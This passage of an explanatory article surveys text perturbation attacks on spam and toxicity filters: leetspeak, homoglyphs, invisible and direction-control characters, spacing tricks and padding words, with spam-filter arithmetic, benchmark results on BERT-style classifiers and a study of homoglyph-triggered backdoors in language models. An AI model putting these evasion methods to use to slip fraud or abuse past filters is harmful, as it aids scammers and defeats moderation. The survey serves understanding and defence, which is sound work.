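# Text perturbation attacks on spam and toxicity filters, from leetspeak and homoglyphs to language-model moderators

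## How a filter reads text and how a person reads it

A text perturbation attack changes the spelling, spacing or encoding of a message so that an automatic filter misjudges it but a person can still read it. Spammers were already using such attacks against email filters in 2002, and users of forums and game chats use them to get past lists of forbidden words. Word lists now work alongside spam filters that learn from examples, toxicity classifiers (trained models that score how abusive or hateful a text is) and, more recently, large language models that judge whether a post breaks a policy. Whether the newest filters share the old weakness depends on its cause. Much of it comes from how software turns text into numbers before the filter judges a message.

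The word "paypal" appears in both honest receipts and fraudulent email. A sender can write it plainly or replace the first "a" with the digit 4. This replacement is an example of leetspeak, spelling that replaces letters with digits or symbols of similar shape. The sender can also replace the same "a" with a Cyrillic letter.

| Spelling | What a reader sees | What the computer stores |
|---|---|---|
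| Plain | paypal | 0070 **0061** 0079 0070 0061 006C |
| Digit for a letter | p4ypal | 0070 **0034** 0079 0070 0061 006C |
| Cyrillic for Latin | pаypal | 0070 **0430** 0079 0070 0061 006C |

The first and third rows look the same in most fonts. The second looks wrong, but nearly all readers would work it out. The computer stores three different sequences of numbers, which don't indicate that the digit and the Cyrillic letter resemble an "a". By numerical distance alone, the digit (52 in decimal) is closer to the Latin letter (97) than the Cyrillic letter (1,072) is.

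### Code points and shapes

The numbers in the table are code points. Unicode, the standard for digital text, has room for 1,114,112 of them and assigns one to each character. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* distinguishes characters from glyphs, the shapes that a font draws on screen, and the standard covers only the characters. A letter shared by several languages has one code point, but letters from different scripts have separate code points even when they look alike. Latin "o", Cyrillic "o" and Greek omicron are three characters, although most fonts draw them almost or exactly alike. One reason is that many older encodings already distinguished them.

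Homoglyphs, characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different code points, are therefore a by-product of deliberate design. A filter for web text also cannot reject every character outside the English alphabet because, as *Fall of Giants* (2021) points out, people on social networks use such characters all the time, including emoji.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used Google Translate to translate "paypal" into Russian. The plain word came back as "PayPal", but the version with one Cyrillic letter came back as "папа", Russian for "father".

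### Word lists and word counts

A filter first splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single characters or bytes. The point at which it fails to recognize an altered word depends largely on which unit it uses.

A word-list filter compares the incoming string with "paypal", finds a different character code in second position and reports no match. An operator can add variants by hand or write looser patterns that skip punctuation and spaces, but looser patterns also catch innocent text. Early filters blocked the name of the English town of Penistone. Email filters nevertheless made extensive use of hand-written rules. In 2004 Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories counted over three hundred hand-coded routines in SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, but reported that filters based on word counts had by then overtaken that approach.

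The model for many of those was the filter that Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described. He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in each pile. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, its spam probability is roughly

p = (b/B) ÷ (2g/G + b/B)

with limits at .01 and .99. The factor of 2 leans towards innocence. For a new message the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral .5 and combines them:

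score = (p₁ × p₂ × …) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × …) + (1−p₁) × (1−p₂) × …]

Graham treated anything that scored above .9 as spam. This cut-off is called the threshold, and most later classifiers also use a score and a threshold.

Suppose, with invented counts, that Graham's filter has been trained on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. "Paypal" has occurred 194 times in spam and 3 times in legitimate mail, and another word in the message has occurred 60 times in spam and 20 times in legitimate mail. The filter gives the two words spam probabilities of .97 and .60. If all the other words are neutral, the message scores .98. Now the sender writes "p4ypal". The filter has no count for it and uses .4, a value Graham chose by trial and error because a never-seen word is probably fairly innocent. The score drops to .50 and the message gets through. Replacing the first "a" with its Cyrillic lookalike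 works at least as well for the sender. The filter reads the result as either one unfamiliar token or the fragments "p" and "ypal", depending on whether it counts Cyrillic letters as part of a word, and in both cases it can't use its counts for "paypal".

This trick works only until recipients have marked enough of these messages as spam. The filter then learns a separate spam probability for the odd spelling, which will be higher than the plain word's because hardly anyone uses that spelling in legitimate mail. Graham expected this and considered it a main strength of filters that learn.

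Such a filter can make two kinds of error: missing spam that scores below the threshold, and flagging a harmless message that scores above it, which is a false positive. Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives, but he trained and tested the filter on his own mail, which is a favourable setting. A single rule that flagged messages containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. He reckoned that for most users losing a real message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. If that is right, an operator cannot counter "p4ypal" just by lowering the threshold to .5 or by treating every unfamiliar word as a sign of spam, because typing errors, surnames and foreign words are unfamiliar too.

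### Character sequences and word pieces

A classifier can also work on short overlapping runs of characters, called n-grams. Cut into threes, "paypal" gives *pay*, *ayp*, *ypa* and *pal*. Replacing the first "a" with a digit or a Cyrillic letter destroys the first two and leaves *ypa* and *pal*, though *pal* is weaker evidence because it also occurs in "palace" and "principal". Replacing both "a"s leaves nothing. N-grams therefore give a short word some protection, but not much. They seem to hold up better in longer texts. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) reports that n-grams stay robust against misspellings meant to hide who wrote a text, while models based on whole words are vulnerable.

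Neural networks brought a different difficulty, because every token they process needs an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Older models that read whole words assigned every word outside the vocabulary to one shared entry, the unknown token. "p4ypal", "paypal" written with Cyrillic lookalike letters, and a rare surname therefore all became the same input, which showed the network that a word was present but not which one.

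Word pieces were meant to help models handle words missing from their vocabulary. BERT, a language model from 2018 that underlies many classifiers, first splits text at the spaces and then cuts each word into pieces from its vocabulary. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) describes the rule as matching the longest known beginning, so that "communicates" becomes "communicate" and "s". In *Adv-BERT* (2020), "robustness" splits into "robust" and "ness", while "adversarial" splits into the less helpful "ad", "vers", "aria" and "l". An altered word also tends to split into unhelpful pieces. Depending on the vocabulary, "p4ypal" might become "p", "4", "yp" and "al", none of which has much to do with payments or fraud.

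A character missing from the vocabulary can still produce the unknown token. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking systems, homoglyphs and invisible characters (code points that show nothing on screen) lead either to that token or to the wrong pieces. The wrong pieces may matter more. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), an attack on BERT introduced the unknown token in only 11% of the attacked sentences of one dataset. The rest reached the model as tokens from its vocabulary.

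Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that models reading word pieces or characters resisted misspelling less well than models reading whole words, even though part of a misspelled word survives in the smaller units. They trained models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then searched each review for the changes of one or two characters most likely to flip the label.

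| Input to the model | Accuracy, no attack | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters only | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

They explain that the unknown token limits the attacker. Nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" has the same effect on a whole-word model, so the attacker has few distinct inputs to try. The other models treat each misspelling as a new input, so the attacker can keep trying until one works.

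This does not quite contradict the case for smaller units. *Noisy Text Data* found that BERT's performance on misspelled text fell further when whole words replaced word pieces, but BERT had been trained on word pieces, so the swap was bound to hurt. A plausible reading is that small units help against accidental errors but hurt against errors someone has searched for. Which kind a real filter faces depends on how much its users experiment.

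*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) studied a related task, detecting machine-written text, using a detector built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. When homoglyphs replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. At 20% of characters, 41% escaped, and the figure was still 41% when the share rose to 30%, or about 89 characters per text. Large language models also mostly work on pieces, but *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the popular ones often recognise a homoglyph and restore the original letter.

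### The evasion attack

In an evasion attack, the sender alters a text so that a filter already in use misjudges it, without changing the filter or its training data. The attack succeeds if the original text scores above the filter's threshold, the altered text scores below it, and a human reader still understands the altered text to mean the same thing.

Boucher and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier on the sentence "You are a coward and a fool", which it rated 96.8% toxic. After they inserted control characters that leave the displayed sentence unchanged, the rating fell to 8.2%. Visible misspellings change what people see, so researchers need to check whether readers still understand the text. In a small check by Pruthi and colleagues, 48 of 50 reviews that had been attacked and misclassified kept their sentiment for readers, compared with 49 of 50 untouched reviews. The check tested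 whether readers could still tell praise from complaint, which is easier than following every word.

Tests usually cap the number of changes allowed in one text, and this cap is called the perturbation budget. *Fact-Saboteurs* defines the attacker's problem as finding, within that budget, the version of the text for which the classifier gives the correct label its lowest score. Pruthi and colleagues define robustness by the worst case, as the share of texts that a classifier still gets right under every permitted change. The budget is a proxy for readability, but a poor one for invisible characters, since a sender can add any number of them without making the text harder to read.

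An attack's effect depends heavily on which word the sender alters. In an example from *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), disguising the offensive word in a comment cut the comment's toxicity score from 3.29 to 0.11, while disguising a word like "he" had little effect.

Character swaps can be used for poisoning as well as evasion. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) place evasion after a model is in service and poisoning during its training. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) uses lookalike letters for poisoning. The attacker plants them in the training data, and the finished model then responds to them as a secret signal. The distinction is less clear for a filter like Graham's, because every message that a user marks as spam becomes training data. An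 altered message is a poisoning attack if the sender is relying on it to become training data.

Paraphrase also differs from misspelling because it leaves no original spelling to recover. A filter can try to recover "paypal" from "p4ypal" by normalisation, which converts variant characters and spellings to a standard form before the filter scores the text. But if a fraudster writes "your payment service" instead of "paypal", every word is already a normal one with a normal token.

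Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, its parameters and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Senders of spam and abuse are normally in the black-box position, since they control their own message but don't know the filter's vocabulary or weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* calls an attack score-based if the attacker gets a score, and decision-based if the attacker gets only the verdict, as when a post appears or vanishes. Scores are not hard to get, since most toxicity classifiers run as online services that other software can query, according to *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024).

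Attacks work better when the attacker knows the model's internals. In *Adv-BERT*, a single misspelling in a randomly chosen word lowered accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 86.1%. Accuracy fell to 69.0% when the misspelled word was the most influential one according to the model's gradients. Attackers can make up for some of that knowledge by querying the filter repeatedly. Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, a figure for machine-learning classifiers in general. An attacker who gets no feedback can still train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the real filter. Graham wanted each user's filter to learn from that user's own mail partly because a spammer who had tuned a message against one filter would then learn little about the others.

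## Kinds of perturbation and their origins

A simple perturbation replaces one "a" in "paypal" with a digit or a Cyrillic letter. Senders also shuffle letters, split words apart, insert invisible characters, spell words phonetically and pad messages with harmless words. The table below sorts these tricks by what the sender changes. Sorting them by the filter step they disturb would be less reliable, because the same change can disturb different steps in different filters. For example, a filter that splits text at spaces treats "m o r t g a g e" as eight words, while one that removes spaces first treats it as "mortgage".

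| What the sender changes | Example | Filter step it disturbs | What a reader notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shape (leetspeak) | "V1DE0 T4PE", from spam of 2003 or earlier | Looking up the word | Digits inside words |
| Letter shape (homoglyphs) | "microsoft" with Russian letters, 2002 | Looking up the word | Nothing in most fonts |
| Letter order and spelling | "langauge", "sooo" | Looking up the word or cutting it into pieces | A slip or some emphasis |
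| Word boundaries | "M O R T G A G E", from spam of 2003 or earlier | Splitting text into words | Odd gaps, or words run together |
| Encoding (invisible characters) | A paper title with 1,000 hidden characters, 2021 | Splitting text and looking up words | Nothing |
| Encoding (direction controls) | "1234" on screen, stored as "4321" | Reading characters in their stored order | Nothing |
| Encoding (deletion controls) | "Hello", overwritten on screen by "Goodbye World" | Reading text that the screen no longer shows | Nothing, if the program obeys the control |
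| Sound (homophones) | "gr8" for "great" | Looking up the word | A spelling to say aloud |
| Added harmless words | A passage on farm leases in a mortgage advertisement | Adding up the evidence | Irrelevant text, unless the sender hides it |

Spammers also added words to their messages, alongside the other tricks and for the same purpose. Strictly speaking, this is not a perturbation, since the original words keep their spelling, spacing and encoding.

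### Leetspeak

Leetspeak developed on the bulletin board systems of the 1980s, computers that people dialled into over a telephone line to exchange messages and files. The name comes from "elite", a status that gave users access to file folders, games and chat rooms that others could not enter. According to some accounts, the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow coined the term in its text files.

Filter evasion is better supported as a use of leetspeak than as its origin, though some users may well have been dodging filters from early on. According to an often repeated theory, users invented the spelling to get past text filters that operators had set up to discourage talk of hacking and software cracking. Some versions place these filters on Internet Relay Chat, which only began in 1988. Other motives fit at least as well. The name, from "elite", refers to rank, and the densest forms, which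 build whole letters from slashes and vertical bars, shut newcomers out, though changing a single letter would have been enough to beat a word list. People also respelled a nickname when someone else had taken the plain version.

For email, there is direct evidence in *The Spammer's Compendium*, where Graham-Cumming (2003) presented eleven tricks from spam he had read while improving POPFile, his free program for sorting mail by word statistics. His examples include "V1DE0 T4PE M0RTG4GE" and, with accented letters instead of digits, "Fántástìç -- eárn mõnéy". He labelled this trick "mundane" and concluded that filters need to undo the replacements. A fixed table is not enough for this, because the digit 1 stands for "i" in "V1DE0", for "l" in "1337", and for the number itself in a price.

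### Homoglyphs and lookalike domain names

The early cases of lookalike characters on the internet come from fraud aimed at people. In July 2000 a scammer used the domain paypai.com, writing it with a capital last letter as "paypaI.com". Techdirt's *Fake PayPal* reported that emails told PayPal users a large sum of money was waiting for them and sent them to a site that took their passwords. A capital "i" and a small "l" look the same in many fonts, and most users didn't notice the difference. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, gives this as the earliest example he and his co-authors found. *Apparent spam scam using Paypal* (Sollitto, 2001), written from PayPal in January 2001, called it perhaps the best known of several such schemes.

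The scam relied on lookalike characters, as filter evasion does, but it deceived people instead of software. Victims mistook the capital "I" in "paypaI.com" for a lowercase "l", while computers processed it correctly. When a spammer puts a Cyrillic letter into "paypal", readers still recognize the word, but the filter fails to match it.

Early research on the problem also dealt with domain names. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher's *The Homograph Attack* (2002) showed how a domain name could be imitated using letters from other scripts. A homograph is a whole word or name that looks like another, while a homoglyph is a single character that looks like another. They proved the attack feasible by registering a version of microsoft.com with Russian letters in place of the "c" and the "o"s. Versions with zeros for "o"s were already registered, but a careful reader can spot a zero. The column suggested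 that browsers could colour foreign letters in an address, highlight names that mix alphabets within a word, and use a map of identical letters to find other names that look similar.

Members of the Unicode mailing list had been discussing the same kind of spoofing at about that time, and Beebe (2002), in *Unicode and Security*, told them that it had now appeared in a prominent journal. Browsers still added support for international domain names between 2002 and 2005, according to Johanson (2005). He warned the vendors in January 2005. Opera replied that it believed its implementation was correct and would not change it, while Mozilla offered a way to switch the feature off. Opera's position had some merit, since software that follows Unicode should treat lookalike letters as different.

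Most browsers now display such an address in Punycode, an encoding limited to basic Latin characters. A fake paypal.com with two Cyrillic letters appears as "xn--pypl-53dc.com", which few people would mistake for the real one. This helps only with addresses, and the same Cyrillic letters in the text of a message still look like Latin ones.

The Unicode Consortium publishes something close to the map of identical letters discussed in the 2002 column. Boucher describes two tables that accompany the Consortium's technical report on security mechanisms. One matches characters that fonts should draw identically, and the other lists characters that people are likely to confuse even if they look slightly different. Boucher and colleagues also tried to find lookalikes automatically. They fed images of all the characters in one font to an image-recognition network, grouped the characters it represented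 similarly, and got results close to the official tables. Filters can use the tables for normalisation, but the tables suit leetspeak less well because readers don't mistake a 4 for an "a".

### Spelling and word boundaries

*Stumbling Blocks* (2024), which tests detectors of machine-written text, distinguishes four main kinds of typing error: inserting a letter, deleting one, substituting one for another, and transposing two. A repeated letter, as in "sooo", counts as an insertion. People also repeat letters for emphasis, so a filter can infer little from the repetition about the writer's intentions.

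In *All You Need is "Love"*, a study of hate-speech detectors, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) require a deliberate typo to make detection less likely, survive an automatic spell checker and leave the word readable. The last two requirements can conflict, because whatever helps a reader recognise the word may also help the spell checker. The researchers' program swaps two letters within a word, favouring letters that are close together. It keeps the first and last letters in place because psychologists have found that changes in the middle of a word do less harm to reading.

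A word of *n* letters allows at most (n−2)(n−3)/2 swaps of two inner letters. "Spam" has only one, "sapm", which an operator could add to a word list by hand. An eight-letter word can have fifteen, so a list covering every long word this way would grow quickly.

One space can split a word of *n* letters in *n*−1 places, and a filter that reads whole words usually recognizes neither half. Some spammers in Graham-Cumming's collection put spaces or other characters between all the letters, as in "F*R*E*E". This regular pattern is easier to undo, and POPFile already rejoined letters separated by the same character.

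Removing spaces does more damage. If a sender deletes all of them, a word-level filter treats the entire comment as one unknown token. Gröndahl and colleagues accept that the result is much harder to read, but argue that people can still recover the message because an English sentence rarely turns into another grammatical sentence when only its spaces change. This argument about ambiguity doesn't show how many readers would make the effort, which matters more to a spammer looking for customers than to someone sending an insult.

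### Changes to the encoding

In 2003 spammers could use HTML, the markup language of web pages and formatted email, to hide words from filters. One message in Graham-Cumming's collection had an HTML comment, which mail programs don't display, between "milli" and "onaire". Another, which he labelled "dastardly", arranged its text in a table of narrow columns, so that readers saw ordinary lines while the underlying code held only vertical strips of letters.

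Only two of his eleven tricks, spaced-out letters and leetspeak, visibly change spelling or spacing. Four hide words or links inside markup or code, four add irrelevant text, and one replaces the words with a picture. Senders had these options because email carries formatted documents, and they have far fewer in a plain comment box on a website.

An invisible Unicode character can do the job of the HTML comment without any HTML. Such characters have legitimate uses. One keeps two neighbouring letters from joining into one shape, according to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models read altered program code. *Fall of Giants* identifies 24 characters that an attacker could exploit. It also describes a phishing method, discovered by the security company Avanan in late 2018, that got malicious links past Microsoft's checks in Office 365 by putting zero-width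 characters in the middle of them. Boucher and colleagues, whose paper has 1,000 invisible characters in its title, report that the SpamAssassin project discussed what to do about zero-width characters in sextortion emails that same year.

A character that the font has no shape for usually still leaves a visible mark, because most software draws an empty box or a question mark in its place.

Direction controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and often share a line with English. They also let a writer store characters in one order and display them in another. Scammers have used this to disguise the file extensions of malware. In Boucher's example, a person sees "Send money to account 1234", but a translation system uses the digits in their stored order and produces a French sentence about account 4321.

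Deletion controls are much older than Unicode, which inherited them from ASCII. Carriage return and delete entered ASCII in 1963 and backspace in 1965, for use with teletypes and punched tape. A carriage return moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so the text after it overwrites the text before it. If a message contains "Hello", a carriage return and then "Goodbye World", the reader sees only "Goodbye World", but a filter still receives "Hello" as well. Most systems do not copy the hidden text to the clipboard, so the sender has to submit the encoded message directly.

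Whether an attacker can use an encoding trick depends on the channel. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checked which techniques survive being composed, sent and displayed on a phone. It kept only invisible characters and homoglyphs, which arrived intact over both SMS and RCS, a newer messaging standard, and looked the same on Android and iOS.

### Sound and added words

The 8 in "gr8" replaces a sound, whereas a leetspeak 8 usually replaces a "B". A table of similar shapes therefore doesn't help with "gr8", or with "seggs", which social media users write for "sex". Some homophones are correctly spelled words. If someone writes "knight" for "night", a spell checker that looks at one word at a time finds nothing to correct, and only the rest of the sentence reveals the substitution. "Unalive", another social media coinage, replaces "kill" with a different word, which makes it closer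 to paraphrase than to perturbation.

Some attacks leave the suspicious words in place and add others to outweigh them. Spammers often hid the added words. Graham-Cumming found white text on a white background, a news report about weapons inspections in Iraq inside a bogus HTML tag, and a mortgage advertisement whose plain-text version discussed renting out vacant farms.

A nonsense word that is new to Graham's filter hardly changes a message's score, but a word that occurs constantly in the recipient's legitimate mail may have a spam probability of .01, which exactly cancels a spam word at .99. A spammer therefore gains much more from guessing which words the recipient's correspondents use than from adding gibberish.

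Gröndahl and colleagues point out that a hateful text may stay hateful when ordinary words are added to it, even though adding hateful words to an ordinary text makes it hateful. Their attack appends ordinary words to hateful text, exploiting classifiers that simply weigh one kind of word against the other.

### Three published classifications

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu sorted spammers' methods into four groups, drawing on the collection of tricks that Graham-Cumming had begun. Tokenization attacks split or modify the features a filter extracts, for instance with spaces or HTML layout. Obfuscation hides the content through encoding or misdirection, including letter substitution. Weak statistical attacks add purely random material, while strong ones add material chosen by an educated guess about what the filter classifies as legitimate.

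Gröndahl and colleagues divided their attacks into three groups of two: word changes (typos and leetspeak), word-boundary changes (adding and removing spaces), and appended words (common English words, or words typical of non-hateful training texts). Boucher and colleagues used four largely different groups: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions.

| Kind of change | Wittel and Wu | Gröndahl and colleagues | Boucher and colleagues |
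|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shape | Obfuscation | Word changes, digits only | Homoglyphs only |
| Letter order and spelling | Not named | Word changes | Excluded as visible |
| Word boundaries | Tokenization | Boundary changes | Excluded as visible |
| Encoding | Tokenization or obfuscation | Not included | Invisible characters, reorderings, deletions |
| Sound | Not named | Not included | Excluded as visible |
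| Added words | Weak or strong statistical | Appended words | Excluded as visible |

The differences follow from what each group of researchers studied. Wittel and Wu wrote about email, so HTML tricks are prominent and hidden Unicode characters don't appear. Their obfuscation group is broad enough to include both "M0RTG4GE" and Base64, a standard encoding that mail programs decode automatically. A filter can remove Base64 by decoding the message, but decoding leaves "M0RTG4GE" unchanged.

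They also name two attacks that don't fit their scheme. One is a message that contains very few words, or little besides a link, so the filter has almost nothing to analyze. The other is "hash breaking", which adds random characters to each copy of a message. Some filters compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of known spam and look for matches. A few random characters can be enough to change the fingerprint, though the words may still be readable to a filter that counts them.

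Gröndahl and colleagues chose changes that are easy to automate and that disturb different parts of a classifier. Their scheme is the closest of the three to what a person could type on an ordinary keyboard, because it has no homoglyphs or invisible characters and its leetspeak only replaces letters with digits. The two kinds of appended word require different knowledge. Anyone can find a list of common English words, but a sender has to know or guess something about the training data to pick words typical of its non-hateful texts.

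Boucher and colleagues deliberately excluded visible changes, arguing that misspellings look out of place and that paraphrases often alter the meaning noticeably. This objection is strong when the attacker needs to deceive the person looking at the text. In one of their scenarios, a government incites violence in a language that a social media company's staff cannot read, and uses hidden characters to defeat the translation software they depend on.

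The objection is weaker for ordinary spam and abuse, because someone who writes "M O R T G A G E" wants the reader to understand the word and may not care whether the spacing looks odd. Restricting the classification to invisible changes did make it easy to reuse, since it depends on how computers encode text, not on the text's subject. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* applies the same four groups to program code.

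### Scripts other than Latin

None of the three classifications has a group for sound or for the parts of a character, though both are important in Chinese. Written Chinese uses thousands of characters and puts no spaces between words, so a sender has none to remove. Most words have only one or two characters, so there are no inner letters to swap.

Many Chinese characters consist of smaller components, which a sender can write side by side for the reader to reassemble. For example, 好 ("good") combines 女 ("woman") and 子 ("child"), so it can be written as 女子. The code point of 好 does not record its components, so a filter that looks up whole characters finds no link between the two versions. It finds an ordinary word instead, because 女子 also means "woman", and readers must use context to work out which meaning was intended. A sender can also swap one component for another to produce a similar-looking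 character, such as 清 ("clear") for 请 ("please").

Substitution by sound offers even more options, since many Chinese characters share a pronunciation. Chinese internet users write 520 for "I love you" because the digits sound roughly like the phrase, whereas leetspeak uses digits that look like letters. In the 2000s, official talk of a "harmonious society" made "harmonise" a wry term for censorship, and users began replacing 和谐, "harmony", with the near-homophone 河蟹, "river crab". Both are real words written with correct characters, and neither a spell checker nor a table of lookalikes connects them.

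Attacks and defenses also vary by script. Several Arabic letters differ only in their dots, and a fluent reader can often supply missing dots from context, as readers of early Arabic manuscripts had to. In Russian text, an attacker replaces the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a", so a rule that converts every Cyrillic lookalike to Latin would repair an English message but damage a Russian one. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner inside ordinary words, so a Persian filter cannot treat every invisible character as a sign of attack.

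## Theory: what altering a word costs the sender and the filter

A sender can combine most of these tricks, so the number of possible spellings grows very fast. No filter can have encountered them all, which seems to favour the sender. But, as Graham expected, once a filter has learned a strange spelling, it usually becomes stronger evidence of spam than the plain word. Whether altered spellings help the sender overall depends on how often senders reuse a spelling, how quickly the filter learns it, and whether the filter can connect it with other spellings of the same word.

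### Counting the spellings

If each letter of a six-letter word has four readable renderings, such as the plain letter, a capital, an accented form and a digit, the word has 4⁶ = 4,096 spellings. If the sender can also put a full stop in any of the five gaps between letters, each gap doubles the count, and the total is 4,096 × 2⁵ = 131,072.

In *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (*American Scientist*, 2007), Brian Hayes examines a much larger figure. Rob Cockerham had calculated on his website that "Viagra" has 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 spellings. He allowed 3 renderings of V, 12 of I, 17 of each A, 2 of G and 3 of R, which gives 62,424 combinations. He also allowed any of 192 printable characters in each of seven positions before, between and after the letters, which multiplies the total by 192⁷.

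Hayes accepts the substitutions as fairly readable but not the insertions, which bury the word in symbols. If insertions were unlimited, he says, even "vicar general" would be a spelling of "Viagra", since it contains the six letters in order. The only insertions he would allow are doubled letters and punctuation or spaces between letters. Without calculating the number, he thinks it safe to assume that this leaves at least a million spellings.

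A computer can easily handle a million strings. An operator who knew the sender's four renderings of each letter could write a single pattern that matches all 131,072 spellings. Hayes describes a short set of rules that a program could use to generate variants, and a filter could use the same rules to recognise them. But the operator has to guess the rules, and every extra rendering raises the risk of matching innocent text. The number of spellings is a bigger problem for a filter that learns from examples, because it can't learn anything about a spelling until one of its examples contains it.

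### What a learned spelling is worth

Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that misspellings made spam easier for his filter to catch. "Viagra" had a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" .9998. These are odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1, so the odds for the misspelling were about 77 times as high. Graham warned that the gap would be smaller for most people, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra, which lowered the spam probability of the correct spelling.

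His formula for combining word probabilities is easier to follow in terms of odds. It is equivalent to

score ÷ (1 − score) = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] × [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] × …

Each word therefore multiplies the odds by its own factor. Suppose a message contains "Viagra" and two other words that count, with invented probabilities of .7 and .4. Together, those two multiply the odds by 1.56. The threshold is again .9, and Graham's default for unseen words was still .4 in 2003.

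| Spelling | Spam probability | Factor | Message score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Viagra" | .9848 | 64.8 | .990 | Blocked |
| A spelling new to the filter | .4 | 0.67 | .509 | Delivered |
| "V1agra", once learned | .9998 | 4,999 | above .999 | Blocked |

The example suits the sender because the other two words are close to neutral. On these figures, replacing "Viagra" with a new spelling changes the result only if the rest of the message scores between about .12 and .93 by itself. Below that range the message gets through even with the plain word, and above it the filter blocks the message even with the new spelling.

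Much of the spam at the time was probably above the range. One message that Graham analysed in 2002 contained more than fifteen words with a spam probability of .99, many of them from the headers. His filter scored only fifteen words, so if the sender had disguised one of them, another with the same probability would have replaced it.

A sender may therefore have to disguise many words at once, and Graham argued that this works only if the sender is the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message. If nine out of ten of a sender's spellings are new to the filter, there is only a 35% chance that all ten altered words in a message are new. If one of them is as familiar as "V1agra", the ten words alone still score .99, even if the other nine are new.

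Wittel and Wu similarly argued that most simple tricks fail against statistical filters because the content that evasion leaves behind is mostly unique to spam. Graham thought that only rewriting the message in less suspicious language was likely to work, but that this took too much effort. Spam software could misspell words automatically but could not rephrase a sales pitch, which he said would require AI. Language models have since removed most of that effort.

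### How long a spelling stays new

In 2003 Graham set his filter to ignore any word it had seen fewer than three times. Suppose each message is neutral except for one altered word, and recipients mark every copy as spam at once. Three copies of each spelling would get through before the filter started using that spelling to judge messages. A sender who directs 10,000 messages at one filter would get 3 through with a single spelling and 300 with a hundred spellings. Getting all 10,000 through would take 3,334 spellings, fewer than the 4,096 available without separators.

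The large number of possible spellings thus helps a sender who uses a new one for almost every message, while Graham's argument applies to a sender who reuses a few. Hayes suspected that programs for generating random spellings existed, but the spam he collected suggested that spammers didn't use them much. His 88,324 messages, collected over three years, contained "V1agra" more than 400 times and few spellings that occurred only once.

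A filter can also relearn more gradually. In Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, Gary Robinson modified Graham's method with a Bayesian calculation for words that have rarely appeared. A simple rule of this kind gives a word seen *n* times, always in spam, a probability of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), which is .50 before any sightings, .75 after two and .83 after four. With the two companion words from the example and Graham's combining formula, five copies would get through before the score passed .9. This slower rule gives senders a little more time, but it also protects rare innocent words, such as a surname that happened to appear in one or two spams.

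A filter that serves one person learns only from that person's mail. Graham suggested that users could share a list of incriminating words. He also suggested that filters should wait to process mail until the user checks for it, since thousands of other people would probably have seen the same spam by then. But a spelling that is new to a shared filter may get past it for everyone who relies on it.

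A filter that generalises across spellings doesn't need training examples of each one. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham described a version of his filter that distinguished "FREE" from "free" and words in a web address from words elsewhere. Its vocabulary rose from about 23,000 tokens to 187,000, which made it more likely to encounter a token it had no probability for. When that happened, it looked for a less specific version of the token, a method he called degeneration.

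In *degeneration*, a post to the SpamBayes filter's mailing list, Peters (2003) replied to a colleague who had listed fourteen fallbacks for "FREE!!!!", ending with plain "free". Peters was sceptical of the reported benefit. Graham was still doubling his counts for legitimate mail, and Peters was not surprised that Graham needed another gimmick to offset that bias.

The fallbacks in that example only remove capitals and exclamation marks, so they would not connect "V1agra" with "Viagra". A similar rule for digits would give a new misspelling the plain word's .9848 instead of .4, which would remove most of the advantage of a new spelling. However, if the filter converted every "V1agra" to "Viagra" before looking it up, it would lose the stronger evidence in the odd spelling. Degeneration avoids this by looking up the exact token first.

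An endless supply of new words could also weaken a filter indirectly. A word's spam probability depends on the share of all spam that contains it, so adding many messages with unique words lowers the probability of every other spam word. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) tested this on a filter that retrained on its own classifications. He sent it up to 341,700 extra spams, each with a single random eight-letter word in the body. The share of real spam it caught fell from 99.80% to about 97%, with 101 of 3,417 real spams getting through. He considered the attack real but impractical, and noted that deleting rarely seen words from the database would defeat it.

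### Filtering as a game with costs

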